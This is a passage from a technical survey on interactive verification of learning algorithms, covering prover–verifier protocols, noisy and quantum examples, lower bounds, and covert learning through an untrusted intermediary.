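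With d = 1,000 there are two million inputs. A sample of 1,000 examples contains a repeated input with probability 22% if all two million can occur, and 39% if only half of them can. If no input repeats, the verifier learns almost nothing from the sample, because the class contains so many halves that could have produced it. The verifier then returns the same function for many different halves, although no function in the class is good for more than one of them.

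The proof applies when ε and δ are below ⅛. For δ = 0.1, it shows that the verifier needs at least about 0.14 · d examples when d is large. The class has VC dimension at most of order d log d, so learning it takes only about a logarithmic factor more examples.

The number of examples needed for verification here is about the square root of the number of inputs, as in identity testing. This saves nothing because learning this class also takes few examples. Goldwasser and colleagues keep so few of the balanced functions that the VC dimension is only roughly the square root of the number of inputs, whereas the class of all balanced functions on two million inputs would have a VC dimension of a million. Mutreja and Shafer describe that larger class as a portfolio problem, in which an agent picks n out of 2n items and hopes that a randomly drawn item will be among them. Learning which items to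 pick takes on the order of n/ε² examples, but verifying a prover's advice takes only about √n/ε², up to a logarithmic factor.

Their lower bound applies only to proper verification. A verifier who accepts hypotheses from outside the class can take the constant function 1, which passes a held-out test with no errors. More generally, if every input has one fixed label, the prover can send the target function, and the verifier needs only on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² examples to check it. This works if the prover can find the target and describe it briefly, and if the verifier can evaluate it.

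### Letting the prover supply the labels

Unlabelled inputs are often much cheaper than labelled ones. A hospital, for example, may have millions of scans that no doctor has examined. Goldwasser and colleagues use this in a method they call query delegation. It assumes that every input has one fixed label, that the prover can query the target, and that the verifier can draw unlabelled inputs from the same distribution as its examples:

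1. The verifier draws a few labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs, shuffles them together and sends them all without labels.
2. The prover returns a label for each.
3. The verifier rejects if any returned label contradicts one that it already has.
4. Otherwise, it outputs the function in the benchmark class that makes the fewest mistakes on the returned labels.

The verifier hides known examples here too, but it needs no special query structure, because all the examples are independent draws from the same distribution. It needs on the order of log(1/δ)/ε labelled examples, whatever the VC dimension. In a variant by Gur and colleagues, the number is (8/ε) · ln(2/δ), which comes to 424 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. A prover who mislabels more than ε/8 = 1.25% of the examples escapes detection with probability below 0.5%. If the prover mislabels fewer, each function's measured error changes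 by at most 1.25 percentage points. The function with the lowest measured error then has an error on the correctly labelled examples within 2.5 percentage points of the best function's.

Query delegation saves labels but not computation. For parities, step 4 is as hard as learning parity with noise (LPN), so Goldwasser and colleagues needed the interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol for sparse functions.

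They also describe a one-message version. Both parties read the unlabelled inputs from a public random string, and the prover publishes labels for them. Anyone who can query the target can later check a few of these labels without the prover's help.

### Leaving the search to an unbounded prover

Gur and colleagues have the prover do the search as well. This gives the result, stated in the first section, that any class is verifiable if the honest prover has unlimited computing power. The prover labels the points as before and names a function h that it claims is nearly the best on them. The verifier must check this claim without searching the class.

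For this they use a protocol by Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Rothblum (2015), which lets a verifier check the output of a very large circuit if the circuit is shallow. Their circuit evaluates every function in the class on every point in parallel, and tests whether any function does noticeably better than h. Its size grows with the number of functions, but its depth grows only with a power of the logarithm of that number. The verifier's work depends mainly on the depth and on the number of points.

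There are 2¹⁰⁰ parities on 100 bits, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 100, so the verifier's work stays polynomial. The honest prover, however, would have to evaluate all of them. The verifier needs about as many labelled examples as in query delegation, so the unbounded prover only saves it running time.

### Counting labelled and unlabelled examples separately

Gur and colleagues verify any finite class properly with on the order of 1/ε labelled examples, under any input distribution. This seems to contradict the lower bound for balanced functions, where Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some classes need on the order of d, however powerful the prover is.

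The results are consistent because the 1/ε figure leaves out the unlabelled inputs. The verifier of Gur and colleagues draws on the order of (VC + log(1/δ))/ε² points in total, where VC is the VC dimension of the class. In the balanced class every label is 1, so an unlabelled input gives the verifier as much information as a labelled example. A verifier with only labelled examples could run Gur and colleagues' protocol by ignoring most of its labels. The lower bound therefore applies to the total number of points, and the protocol draws enough to satisfy it.

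| Result | Labels | Labelled examples | All points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query delegation (Goldwasser and colleagues) | fixed | order log(1/δ)/ε | order (VC + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Unbounded prover (Gur and colleagues) | fixed | (8/ε) · ln(2/δ) | order (VC + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Lower bound for balanced functions (Goldwasser and colleagues) | always 1 | no separate bound | at least order d |
| Lower bound for every class (Mutreja and Shafer) | noisy | at least order √VC/ε² | at least order √VC/ε² |

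In Mutreja and Shafer's hard case, the verifier may already know the input distribution, so unlabelled inputs do not help. It needs labels, and it cannot use the comparison in step 3, which requires fixed labels.

### Verifying what an algorithm would have produced

Many algorithms in use have no guarantee relative to a benchmark class but usually work well. Mutreja and Shafer therefore define a version of PAC verification whose benchmark is a particular algorithm A. The verifier's output must have error at most A's expected error plus ε. They use the expected error because the verifier cannot know how well A did in a particular run on examples the verifier never saw.

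They give a protocol for statistical query algorithms, which have no access to individual examples. Each query returns the share of the population that has some property, accurate to within τ. The algorithm can send queries in batches and base each batch on earlier answers. The verifier runs the algorithm, passes each batch to the prover and checks the answers with an identity test.

The number of examples needed depends on how many groups a batch of questions divides the population into. Ten questions about ten separate age brackets create at most 11 groups, whereas ten unrelated yes-or-no questions can create 1,024. With s groups, the verifier needs on the order of √s/τ² examples, up to logarithmic factors. If the batch includes a question about every possible combination of the s groups, answering it without a prover takes on the order of s/τ² examples. For s = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, that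 is about 10,000 examples with a prover and a million without, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The definition also covers tasks other than prediction. In one of Mutreja and Shafer's examples, the data are random edges from an unknown network of n nodes, and the task is to choose a small set of nodes that touches nearly every edge. A greedy algorithm repeatedly takes an edge that the set does not touch and adds both ends. The resulting set is at most twice as large as the smallest possible one. If every node has only a few edges, the prover can send a map of the whole network, and the verifier can test the map with on the order of √n random edges, then run the greedy algorithm on the map. Without a prover, getting within a factor of two takes on the order of n random edges.

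The verifier's result must be about as good as the greedy algorithm's result on the real network, which can be better than the algorithm's worst case. For example, if the network consists of separate four-node paths, the algorithm finds the smallest set when it takes the middle edges first. On the same network, a benchmark of "at most twice the smallest" would permit a set containing every node.

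If the client already knows the size of the smallest set, verification needs far fewer samples, as it does in realizable learning. The prover names a set of that size, and the verifier checks that it touches every edge in a random sample. About 460 edges are enough to reject, with probability 0.99, any set that misses more than 1% of the edges, however large the network is.

### Testable verification

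Testable verification, the last of the three versions in the first section, protects the verifier even if the inputs do not follow the expected distribution. Bun and colleagues give a lower bound on the number of examples this requires, based on the Rademacher complexity of the function class. This measures how much better than chance the best function in the class fits, on average, m inputs drawn from the expected distribution and labeled by coin flips. If it is above 4ε for some m of at least order 1/ε⁴, testable verification needs at least on the order of √m examples.

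This is again because a verifier cannot detect missing inputs until some input repeats. Suppose only about m randomly chosen inputs ever occur, each labeled by a coin flip. With far fewer than √m examples, the verifier cannot tell this from randomly labeled inputs from the expected distribution. A dishonest prover can then claim that no function beats guessing, although some function in the class fits the m labels well.

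For parities on n bits, n/2 random inputs are almost certainly linearly independent, so whatever their labels, some parity fits them. When n is large enough relative to 1/ε⁴, testable verification of parities therefore takes at least on the order of √n examples. Gur and colleagues' protocol for the largest Fourier coefficients uses a number of examples that does not depend on n, but it is sound only for uniform inputs with fixed labels.

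Bun and colleagues connect verification to a weaker form of identity testing. The weaker test checks only whether some function in a given class has a noticeably different average on the real inputs than on uniform ones. It needs far fewer samples than a full test of uniformity, which is impractical for long inputs. For a class of VC dimension d, on the order of d/ε² samples are enough, or about 10,000 for parities on 100 bits with ε = 0.1. In their medical example, the inputs are the features of patients with some disease, and the test looks for a small decision tree that picks out an overrepresented group.

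Such a test gives a verification protocol for any input distribution. The prover sends a hypothesis and a complete description of D. The verifier tests whether any function in the class has a noticeably different error under the description than under the real D. If the description passes, the verifier can use it to calculate the lowest error in the class without drawing more examples. The certificates for thresholds work similarly, but the prover describes only the probabilities of 2d + 1 bins.

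For unions of k intervals, this approach lowers the number of examples the verifier needs from √k/ε^2.5 to √k/ε², which matches Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound. Bun and colleagues also obtain the first bound of this kind for unions of k disjoint rectangles in n dimensions, of order k^(6/7) · logⁿ(k) times a polynomial in 1/ε. In two dimensions, with natural logarithms and the other factors set to 1, this is below k only when k exceeds about 3 × 10²⁴. Bun and colleagues count only the verifier's examples and assume that the honest prover knows D exactly, though they expect that efficient provers are possible in these cases.

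As a partial converse, a testable verification protocol can be used to test whether the labels in a dataset are coin flips or whether some function in the class predicts them. The tester runs the verifier on the data and plays the prover itself, acting as if the labels were coin flips. If the labels really are coin flips, the verifier accepts a hypothesis with an error near 50%. If some function predicts them well, a sound verifier must either reject or find a hypothesis with a clearly lower error.

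### What membership queries add when the inputs may not be uniform

Testable learning applies the same safeguard to a learner who works without a prover. The learner may reject if the inputs do not follow the expected distribution, but any hypothesis it outputs must be nearly as accurate as the best in the class. Bun and colleagues cite a concurrent result that testable learning with membership queries cannot be faster than ordinary agnostic learning from random examples under the expected distribution.

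Learning parities with queries illustrates this. Suppose the real inputs come from a hidden random set that is huge but contains only a tiny fraction of all strings. On this set the target follows a parity with 10% exceptions, and everywhere else its labels are random. The learner's random examples then look like LPN examples. Its queries on new strings return only random labels, because it cannot find members of the hidden set beyond those it has already drawn.

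If LPN is hard, no fast learner can distinguish this case from uniform inputs with a random target, where it must not reject. It therefore cannot reject here either, and has to output a hypothesis nearly as good as the hidden parity from random examples alone. The hardness of LPN makes this infeasible. If the inputs were guaranteed to be uniform, the Goldreich–Levin algorithm would quickly find a heavy parity with the same queries.

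Queries can still help a testable learner output a decision tree. Earlier testable learners for decision trees output other kinds of hypotheses. Bun and colleagues use queries to label uniformly random inputs, learn a decision tree from them, and then test whether its error carries over to the real inputs. For trees of size s, this takes time (n/ε)^O(log(s/ε)), essentially the same as the earlier learners. With only random examples, they can still output a decision tree, but they guarantee only that its error is at most ε plus three times the best error.

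## Noisy labels and weaker data: where interaction stops helping

Even with uniform inputs, the protocols of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Gur and colleagues require each input to have one fixed label, because the verifier treats a single contradiction as proof of a lie. When the same input can have different labels, an honest prover contradicts the verifier too, which makes it much harder to verify a claim that no good hypothesis exists.

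### Labels that vary from draw to draw

The distributional version of agnostic learning does not assume that a function f determines every label. With labels written as 1 and −1, let φ(x) be the average label of input x. A fixed label gives φ(x) = 1 or −1, a coin flip gives 0, and a label of 1 that noise flips 10% of the time gives 0.8.

The Fourier algebra carries over with φ in place of f. A parity χ_S still has an error of ½ − ½φ̂(S), but the squared coefficients no longer have to add up to 1:

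Σ_S φ̂(S)² = E[φ(x)²]

For a parity with 10% noise, the total is 0.64, which comes from a single coefficient of 0.8 squared. All the other coefficients are exactly zero. In the withheld-parity example, where the exceptions were fixed, the parity also had a coefficient of 0.8, but the squares of the other coefficients added 0.36, bringing the total to 1. For coin-flip labels, the total is 0.

This total also determines how often two independently drawn labels of the same input agree. They agree with probability ½ + ½E[φ(x)²], which is 100% for fixed labels, 82% for a parity with 10% noise and 50% for coin flips. The verifier cannot measure this probability directly, because it would have to draw some input twice. With 100-bit inputs, that takes on the order of 10¹⁵ examples.

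For a learner without a prover, it makes little difference whether each input has a fixed label or gets fresh noise every time it is drawn. Caro and colleagues prove that under uniform inputs, an algorithm that learns from random examples with fixed labels also learns from examples with fresh noise, if it aims for slightly smaller ε and δ. The proof relies on the fact, familiar from learning parity with noise (LPN), that fresh and fixed noise look the same unless an input repeats.

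### What a membership query returns

With noisy labels, the term "membership query" becomes ambiguous. Suppose a hospital asks for the diagnosis for a certain medical record. If it asks about the same patient twice, it gets the same answer, so the noise is persistent, but if it asks about another patient with an identical record, it may get a different answer, because each query returns a fresh draw.

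If each query draws a fresh label, the prover can remove the noise by repeating queries. At a noise rate of 10%, the majority of nine answers is the more likely label 99.9% of the time. Repetition doesn't help against persistent noise, because the same query always returns the same label, but the prover can still average over different inputs, as the Goldreich–Levin algorithm does.

The earlier protocols still apply if the verifier's examples contain the same noise as the prover's answers, because the labels are then fixed and the noise is part of the target. If the noise in the two is independent, with a rate of 10% in each, an honest answer contradicts a known example 18% of the time, so those protocols would reject honest provers. This comparison is an inference from the definitions, not a theorem of Caro and colleagues.

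### A prover with quantum examples

In 2023, Caro and colleagues studied a classical verifier with ordinary random examples and an untrusted prover with a quantum computer. The prover has quantum examples instead of membership queries. For a fixed function f, a quantum example is a state of n + 1 quantum bits (qubits) that contains every pair (x, f(x)) with equal weight. Measuring it directly yields one random pair and destroys the rest, so a quantum example is at least as useful as an ordinary one.

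The prover can learn more from the state by processing it before measuring. It applies a standard operation, the Hadamard gate, to each qubit, which makes the contributions of different inputs reinforce or cancel each other, and then measures all the qubits. Half of the time the last qubit reads 0 and the attempt fails. Otherwise the other n qubits give a set S, and each S appears with probability f̂(S)². This procedure, called quantum Fourier sampling, finds the withheld parity in 64% of successful attempts. The chance of missing it in 20 attempts is below 0.1%, whatever the input length.

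For noisy labels, Caro and colleagues define a quantum example that contains only one label for each input. For every request, the source draws these labels at random and sends the quantum example for that labelling, so the noise is fixed within each example and redrawn for the next. They use this definition because nobody knows how to do Fourier sampling with the more obvious quantum example, which contains both labels of each input, weighted by their probabilities.

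With these examples, a successful attempt returns S with probability

φ̂(S)² + (1 − E[φ(x)²]) / 2ⁿ

The noise only makes some successful attempts return a uniformly random set. For a parity with 10% noise, 64% of successful attempts return the right set and the other 36% return a random one. Learning parity with noise (LPN) is therefore easy from quantum examples, though it seems infeasible from ordinary random ones.

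The quantum advantage depends on knowing the input distribution. If the distribution can be arbitrary, Caro and colleagues prove that a learner needs as many quantum examples as it would need ordinary ones, up to logarithmic factors. Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound on the verifier's examples also holds when the prover is quantum.

### Checking the list against a known total

The prover can find the heavy coefficients, but the verifier still needs to know that none is missing. Caro and colleagues use the total of the squared coefficients for this. They assume that the verifier knows two numbers a and b with a² ≤ E[φ(x)²] ≤ b², and that no nonzero coefficient is smaller than some threshold ϑ in absolute value. The protocol then takes one round:

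1. The verifier asks for a list of all parities with nonzero coefficients.
2. An honest prover finds them by quantum Fourier sampling and sends the list.
3. The verifier rejects if the list has more than 64b²/ϑ² entries. Otherwise it estimates each listed coefficient from its own random examples.
4. If the squares of the estimates sum to less than a² − ε²/8, the verifier rejects. Otherwise it outputs the listed parity with the largest estimate.

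Suppose the average label is φ = 0.5χ_S + 0.3χ_T. The parity χ_S has an error of 25% and χ_T has 35%, and the squared coefficients sum to 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. If a dishonest prover lists only T, the verifier finds a sum of 0.09 and rejects if it knows that the total is 0.34.

The guarantee has α = 1 and holds for ε ≥ 2√(b² − a²). For ε = 0.1, the verifier must know the total to within an interval of width 0.0025. If the labels come from a fixed function with noise added at rate η, the total is (1 − 2η)², so the verifier would have to know a noise rate near 10% to within about 0.04 percentage points in either direction. For functions with k nonzero coefficients, the condition is ε ≥ 4k√(b² − a²). With k = 5 and the same ε, the verifier must know the total a hundred times as precisely.

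The number of random examples does not depend on n, but it grows as 1/ε⁴. For a list of two parities, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 137 million examples.

Noisy parities satisfy both assumptions, so if LPN is hard, the verifier could not learn efficiently without the prover. For fixed labels, Caro and colleagues know of no such hardness result under the same assumption that small coefficients are zero. That assumption excludes the withheld-parity example, where an honest prover's list would account for only 0.64 of a total of 1. The interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol can handle that example because it does not need the assumption.

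The verifier's check does not depend on how the prover found the list. If each membership query returns a fresh draw of the label, a classical prover could find the list with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, since noise lowers the coefficients but leaves the heavy ones detectable. This is also an inference, because the theorems of Caro and colleagues on noisy labels concern quantum provers.

### Why the total has to be known

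Without the total, the verifier cannot separate noise from omissions. Let h be the real-valued function built from the prover's list. The verifier can measure its squared loss on random examples, but this loss has two parts:

E[(y − h(x))²] = E[(φ(x) − h(x))²] + (1 − E[φ(x)²])

The first part is the distance between h and the true average label, which grows when coefficients are missing. The second part is noise that no hypothesis can remove. In the example with two parities, the incomplete list gives h = 0.3χ_T, with a loss of 0.25 + 0.66 = 0.91. If χ_T were the only parity with a nonzero coefficient, the same h would also have a loss of 0.91, but all of it would be noise. A verifier that knows E[φ(x)²] can work out how much of the loss is noise. When each x has a fixed label, the noise part is zero.

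Caro and colleagues base a second protocol on the same identity. The prover sends its estimates of the coefficients along with the list. The verifier then needs to estimate only one average, but the honest prover has to do more work.

They also prove that the assumption about the total cannot be relaxed much. Suppose a = 0, so that the labels may be coin flips, and the only alternative is a parity with 10% noise. An efficient verifier for ε = 0.8/3 ≈ 0.27 would then give an efficient way to tell the two apart. As in Bun and colleagues' test for coin-flip labels, the tester runs the verifier and plays the prover itself. An ordinary computer can play the prover quickly because Fourier sampling of coin-flip labels would return uniformly random sets. For coin flips, the verifier usually outputs a parity with 50% error. For a noisy parity, it usually either rejects or outputs a parity with at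 most 10% + 27% = 37% error.

Telling noisy parities from coin flips is the decision version of LPN, which cryptographers also assume to be hard, so an efficient verifier would break this assumption. Even with unlimited computing power, the task takes on the order of n random examples, so the verifier needs that many too. The protocol above requires ε ≥ 2√(b² − a²). When a = 0, this argument rules out ε = ⅓√(b² − a²), so no efficient protocol can improve on the protocol's condition by more than a factor of six.

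The argument should also apply to a classical prover with membership queries, if the noise in its answers is independent of the noise in the verifier's examples. When the labels are coin flips, the answer to each new query is also a coin flip, which anyone can generate without access to the target. If the noise is persistent, they only need to record each answer and repeat it whenever the same query recurs. This extension is an inference from the proof.

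### Noise in the prover's machine

A quantum prover may also have a faulty computer. In *Classical Verification of Quantum Learning Advantages with Noises*, Ma, Su and Deng (2024) consider a machine that flips each measured bit independently with some probability, while the labels stay fixed.

At a flip rate of 6%, a Fourier sample of 1,000 bits comes out without any error only about once in 10²⁷ attempts. Waiting for a clean sample is therefore hopeless. Ma and colleagues recover the heavy parities from corrupted samples by building the sets one bit at a time:

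1. Keep a short list of candidates for the first bits of the heavy sets.
2. Extend each candidate by a 0 and by a 1.
3. Match every sample to the candidate that differs from it in the fewest positions.
4. Keep the candidates with the most matches and go on to the next bit.

The method works because it matches a sample to a particular wrong candidate only if noise flips at least half of the positions where that candidate differs from the right one. This happens with probability at most the flip rate, however many positions differ. If θ is the smallest squared coefficient that the method must find, each step compares at most 4/θ candidates. So at a flip rate of at most θ/10, the method correctly matches at least 60% of the samples that belong to a candidate on the list.

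For a coefficient of 0.8, θ is 0.64, so the method tolerates a flip rate of up to 6.4%. By the bound in the proof, about 6,000 successful attempts are enough for 1,000-bit inputs and a failure probability of 1%. For a coefficient of 0.1, the flip rate has to be below 0.1%, and the number of successful attempts rises to about 24 million.

In the verification protocol, the prover sends its corrupted samples and the verifier does the matching itself. The verifier then estimates the coefficients from random examples and compares the sum of their squares with 1. As in the earlier protocol, Ma and colleagues assume that no nonzero coefficient is smaller in magnitude than a known threshold τ. Leaving out any nonzero coefficient therefore lowers the sum by at least τ², and the verifier rejects if its estimate is below 1 − τ²/2. For the AND of two bits, τ is ½ and the cutoff is 0.875, so the verifier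 rejects a list with only three of the four coefficients, whose squares sum to 0.75.

Soundness does not depend on the quality of the prover's machine, but an honest prover may fail the check if its machine is too noisy. Ma and colleagues give the permitted flip rate as order ε². However, the protocol has to find every coefficient of size τ, which requires a flip rate of order τ² by their theorem on the matching method.

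### A prover that the verifier could imitate

The coin-flip argument is a special case of a result by Caro, Eisert and colleagues (2024) in *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing*. They consider tasks in which a tester must accept one known instance and reject every member of a set of others. For example, the tester might have to accept coin-flip labels and reject every parity. They prove that if the verifier could imitate the honest prover's behaviour on the known instance, interaction cannot reduce the number of queries the verifier needs.

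The proof turns the protocol into a tester that needs no outside prover. The tester runs the verifier on the unknown data and simulates the honest prover, always acting as if the data came from the instance that should be accepted. If that assumption is true, the run is honest, and by completeness the verifier accepts with high probability. If it is false, the simulated prover is dishonest, and by soundness the verifier accepts only with small probability. The tester is therefore correct with high probability, and it makes only the verifier's queries. If every tester needs at least m queries, so does the verifier.

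The tester needs to imitate the prover only on an instance it knows in advance. On other instances, the honest prover may have data or abilities that the tester lacks. When the imitation is fast, the same proof also gives a lower bound on the verifier's running time. If a lone tester needs time C and the imitation takes time C_P, the verifier needs time at least C − C_P.

The 2024 paper applies the theorem mainly to quantum memory. Suppose a machine receives copies of an unknown n-qubit state and must tell whether the state is completely random or pure, meaning that it contains no classical randomness. A machine that can measure two copies together needs only a constant number of copies, while one that measures them one at a time needs on the order of 2^(n/2), or about 10¹⁵ for 100 qubits. The weaker machine still needs that many if it can exchange only classical messages with an untrusted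 stronger one, because the completely random state is known and the weaker machine could calculate how an honest prover would behave on it.

This changes if the verifier can send the copies themselves to the prover. The tester then cannot imitate the prover, because it cannot store and jointly measure unknown states. Caro and colleagues give a protocol for this case in which the verifier needs only a constant number of copies.

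For learning problems, the theorem may still allow a prover to reduce the number of copies the verifier needs. Reconstructing an unknown d-dimensional quantum state to accuracy ε takes on the order of d³/ε² copies if the learner measures them one at a time. The theorem shows only that a verifier exchanging ordinary messages with a prover needs at least on the order of d^(3/2)/ε² copies. This bound comes from a simpler task, distinguishing the completely random state from others, which takes fewer copies than reconstruction.

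### Parities from estimated averages

The theorem also covers verifiers with weaker data. Suppose the verifier can make only statistical queries, which return the average of a function of a labelled example to within a tolerance t, while the prover has individual random examples. The labels are either coin flips or follow one of the 2ⁿ parities exactly.

A verifier working alone needs very many queries. By Parseval's identity, replacing coin-flip labels with a parity's labels changes a query's average by more than t for at most 1/t² parities. For all the others, the source may return the coin-flip value, so the query cannot rule them out. With n = 100 and t = 0.01, each query rules out at most 10,000 of about 10³⁰ parities, so the verifier needs on the order of 10²⁶ queries.

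The prover can solve the same problem by Gaussian elimination with little more than 100 examples. If it finds a parity, it can tell the verifier which one, and the verifier can confirm it with a single query. But when the labels are coin flips, the prover has to convince the verifier that no parity fits. An honest prover then has only random labels, which the verifier could generate itself. By the theorem, the verifier still needs exponentially many queries.

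Caro and colleagues extend this to agnostic learning of parities. A verifier that could learn to within ε = ¼ would get a parity whose error is 0 if the labels come from a parity and 50% if they are coin flips. It could then distinguish the two cases with one more query, so verifying agnostic parity learning also takes 2^Ω(n) statistical queries.

The 2023 protocol works with statistical queries too, and it needs only on the order of b²/ϑ² of them. This does not contradict the lower bound, because the protocol requires the verifier to know the total of the squared coefficients. The total is 1 for a noiseless parity and 0 for coin flips, so a verifier that knows the total is 1 has already ruled out coin flips. One query is then enough to check the parity the prover names.

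### Why fixed labels escape the argument

In the interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol, the verifier also has weaker data than the prover, yet interaction helps. The following explanation is an inference from the proofs. The no-go theorem requires a single instance that the tester knows in advance and on which it can imitate the honest prover. With fresh noise, coin-flip labels are such an instance. With fixed labels, the closest equivalent is a function whose labels are set once by coin flips. Random examples of it look just like fresh coin flips, but there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible functions, and the honest prover's answers depend on which one is the target, which the tester doesn't know in advance.

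The verifier can therefore detect a dishonest prover who answers at random, because it has already seen the labels of some of the inputs and an honest prover would return exactly those labels. With 26 known examples in a round, random answers match all of them about once in 67 million rounds. If the noise were drawn anew for each query, even honest answers would match coin-flip labels only half of the time, so a mismatch would not show that the prover was dishonest.

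A lone tester runs the verifier itself, so it knows which inputs the verifier has labels for. It could try to avoid contradictions by returning the correct label for each of those inputs and a coin flip for every other input. These answers would pass the check, and for a randomly chosen function they would look exactly like an honest prover's. If the target has a hidden parity, however, the coin flips would conceal it, and the verifier could accept an incomplete list. This does not violate soundness, which protects the verifier only against provers who do not know its private examples. The tester then cannot tell whether the target has a hidden parity, because it gets the same result either way.

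The theorem does apply if the instance to accept is one particular function that everyone knows. One example is the first section's parity of ten ANDs, which no parity predicts noticeably better than guessing. A verifier can tell this function from every parity by checking 20 random examples against it. If the target were a parity, all 20 would match only about once in a million times. By the theorem, a prover cannot reduce the number of examples below what a lone tester needs, but that number is already small.

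In an intermediate case, the verifier's examples are noisy but the prover's are not. Caro and colleagues note that their theorem covers this case, but they leave open which tasks it gives a useful lower bound for.

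## Querying through a party that reads and may alter the answers

In PAC verification, the prover learns the target before the verifier does, which a client may not want. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) studies a learner who chooses its own membership queries but has to send them through an intermediary. The intermediary reads every query and reply, and may change the replies.

In one example, a biologist, Alice, wants to model which molecules bind to a certain protein. Each experiment is a membership query, because Alice chooses a molecule and observes whether it binds. Anyone can watch the experiments in her lab, and when she has to quarantine, an untrusted colleague, Bob, records the results. A drug company that pays an outside lab to test compounds is in the same position. The lab could sell the results to a competitor, reveal which molecular features the company is interested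 in, charge more for data that looks valuable, or save money by supplying faulty data.

Alice therefore wants Bob to learn nothing useful about the target or her aim, and she wants to notice if he alters a reply in a way that matters. In *Cryptographic Sensing* (2019), Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues had already asked how to measure an object so that an observer cannot make sense of the measurements, but they did not consider an observer who changes the results. In *Private Sequential Learning* (2018), the eavesdropper sees the queries but not the replies, though the queries alone can reveal a lot. For example, someone who searches for a number between 0 and 1,000 by halving the range asks about 500 and then about 250 or 750, so the second query reveals the first reply.

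### What Bob may learn

Bob sees the labels of all the molecules Alice asks about, so he must learn something. Canetti and Karchmer require that he learn no more than he could from random examples. They define this with a simulator, an efficient program that produces fake records of the conversation. The simulator receives the number of queries and random examples of the target, but not Alice's benchmark class, which might be all parities over the bits she thinks are relevant.

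An opponent chooses the target, the benchmark class, ε and δ, and then receives either a real record or a fake one that contains only random examples and no trace of Alice's aim. The queries are secret if no polynomial-time opponent can tell the two apart noticeably better than by guessing. In that case, anything Bob can efficiently work out from the real record, he could also work out from the fake one.

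The number of queries is not secret. In the construction below, unless Alice adds dummy queries, this number reveals how many bits she suspects, though not which ones. The definition also gives no real protection if the target is easy to learn from random examples, since Bob can then learn it too.

### Masking a query

Canetti and Karchmer begin with a hidden parity on a set K of the n bits. K contains each bit with probability 1/√n, and fresh noise flips each label with the same probability. For n = 10,000, K has about 100 bits and 1% of the labels are wrong. As before, eᵢ is the string whose only true bit is bit i. Without an observer, Alice could simply query eᵢ, because its label shows whether K contains i. To hide the question, she does the following:

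1. She queries n random strings and notes the replies.
2. For each bit i she suspects, she secretly picks some of these strings, each with probability 1/√n, and adds them modulo 2.
3. She flips each bit of the sum with probability 1/√n, adds eᵢ and queries the result.
4. She adds the reply to the earlier replies for the strings she picked. The total is a vote on whether K contains i.
5. She repeats all this with new random strings and takes the majority for each bit.

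Suppose there are 5 bits, K = {2, 5}, and Alice asks about bit 2. She picks 10110 and 11001, whose sum is 01111. She flips the fourth bit to get 01101, adds 01000 and queries 00101. Its label is 1, because exactly one of bits 2 and 5 is 1. The two strings she picked both have label 0, so the three labels total 1 and she correctly concludes that K contains bit 2. If she had flipped the fifth bit instead of the fourth, the total would have been 0, because K also contains bit 5.

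The masked query looks random if learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard at this low noise rate. The hidden parity is Alice's choice of strings. The first bits of the n random strings form one input, and the first bit of the mask is the parity of that input over the strings she picked, flipped with probability 1/√n. The same holds for every other position, so a mask consists of n LPN examples. Without the flips, Bob could guess that Alice was asking about bit 2, subtract e₂ and solve for her choice by Gaussian elimination. A solution with about 100 strings would confirm his guess, since a wrong guess would give about 5,000.

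The flips and the noise in the replies make each vote unreliable. For n = 10,000, a vote is right about 50.9% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 89,000 repetitions are enough to get all the bits right with probability 0.99. If Alice suspects every bit, each repetition takes 20,000 queries, for a total of about 1.8 billion. If she didn't need secrecy, she could query each eᵢ seven times and take the majority, which would take 70,000 queries.

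She could save queries by using shorter inputs, but they would be less secure. The guessing method from the second section finds K from the random replies in about e^√n attempts for n-bit inputs. That is more than 10⁴³ attempts for 10,000 bits but only about 10¹⁴ for 1,000 bits, which a well-equipped opponent could manage.

Masking also takes away Alice's control over which experiments she runs. Canetti and Karchmer note that some queries are expensive or impractical, such as a test on an unstable compound. Masked queries look like random strings, so she cannot restrict them to compounds that are easy to make.

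### Detecting altered replies

Alice needs random examples that Bob does not know in order to catch him if he changes replies. In Canetti and Karchmer's protocol, she tosses a coin before each round. If it lands heads, she runs the covert learning algorithm with its masked queries. If it lands tails, she sends only inputs from her private examples and rejects if any reply contradicts a label she already has.

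Bob cannot tell learning rounds from test rounds, because masked queries look like random strings. If he changes even one reply in a test round, Alice catches him. She merges the lists of parities from all the learning rounds, so one honest learning round is enough. To make her accept an incomplete list, Bob therefore has to interfere in every learning round and in no test round. With seven rounds, he has a 1 in 128 chance of guessing correctly which are which. A learning round may also fail without his interference, but Alice can make this as unlikely as she likes.

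The comparison in the test rounds assumes every input has one fixed label. It also requires many private examples, because a test round must contain as many queries as a learning round. In the protocols of Gur and colleagues, the verifier hides a single known example among Q queries, so it needs far fewer examples than labels.

Canetti and Karchmer define soundness as a limit on the probability that the model is bad, given that Alice accepts. Their procedure does not meet this definition. If Bob replaces every reply with a coin flip, Alice almost always rejects, but when she does accept, her list almost certainly lacks the target's heavy parities. The procedure instead limits the overall probability that she accepts a bad model, which is what PAC verification requires.

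### A gap in the proof for general targets

Step 4 of the masking procedure adds about 100 replies, which works only because each reply is right 99% of the time. If the target differed from a parity on 10% of inputs, a sum of 100 replies would be right with probability only about 0.5 + 10⁻¹⁰. For arbitrary noiseless targets, Canetti and Karchmer therefore use a different method to mask the queries of the Goldreich–Levin algorithm. They state that Alice can find every heavy Fourier coefficient whose parity involves O(log n) bits. From these she gets a hypothesis whose error is at most four times that of the best polynomial-size decision tree, plus a small allowance. The result assumes that LPN with a constant noise rate is hard even for subexponential-time algorithms.

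The proof in the September 2021 version has a mistake. To decode a reply, Alice multiplies it by χ_s(r), where s is the secret string behind the mask and r is a new random string. The proof relies on this sign being 1 slightly more often than −1. But the construction never uses s = 0, and for every other s, the sign is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The product is therefore also equally likely to be 1 or −1, whatever Bob replied. The supporting lemma's advantage of 1/(3n²) comes from treating a failure probability of up to 2e^(−log(n)/10) as negligible, although that bound is far larger than 1/n².

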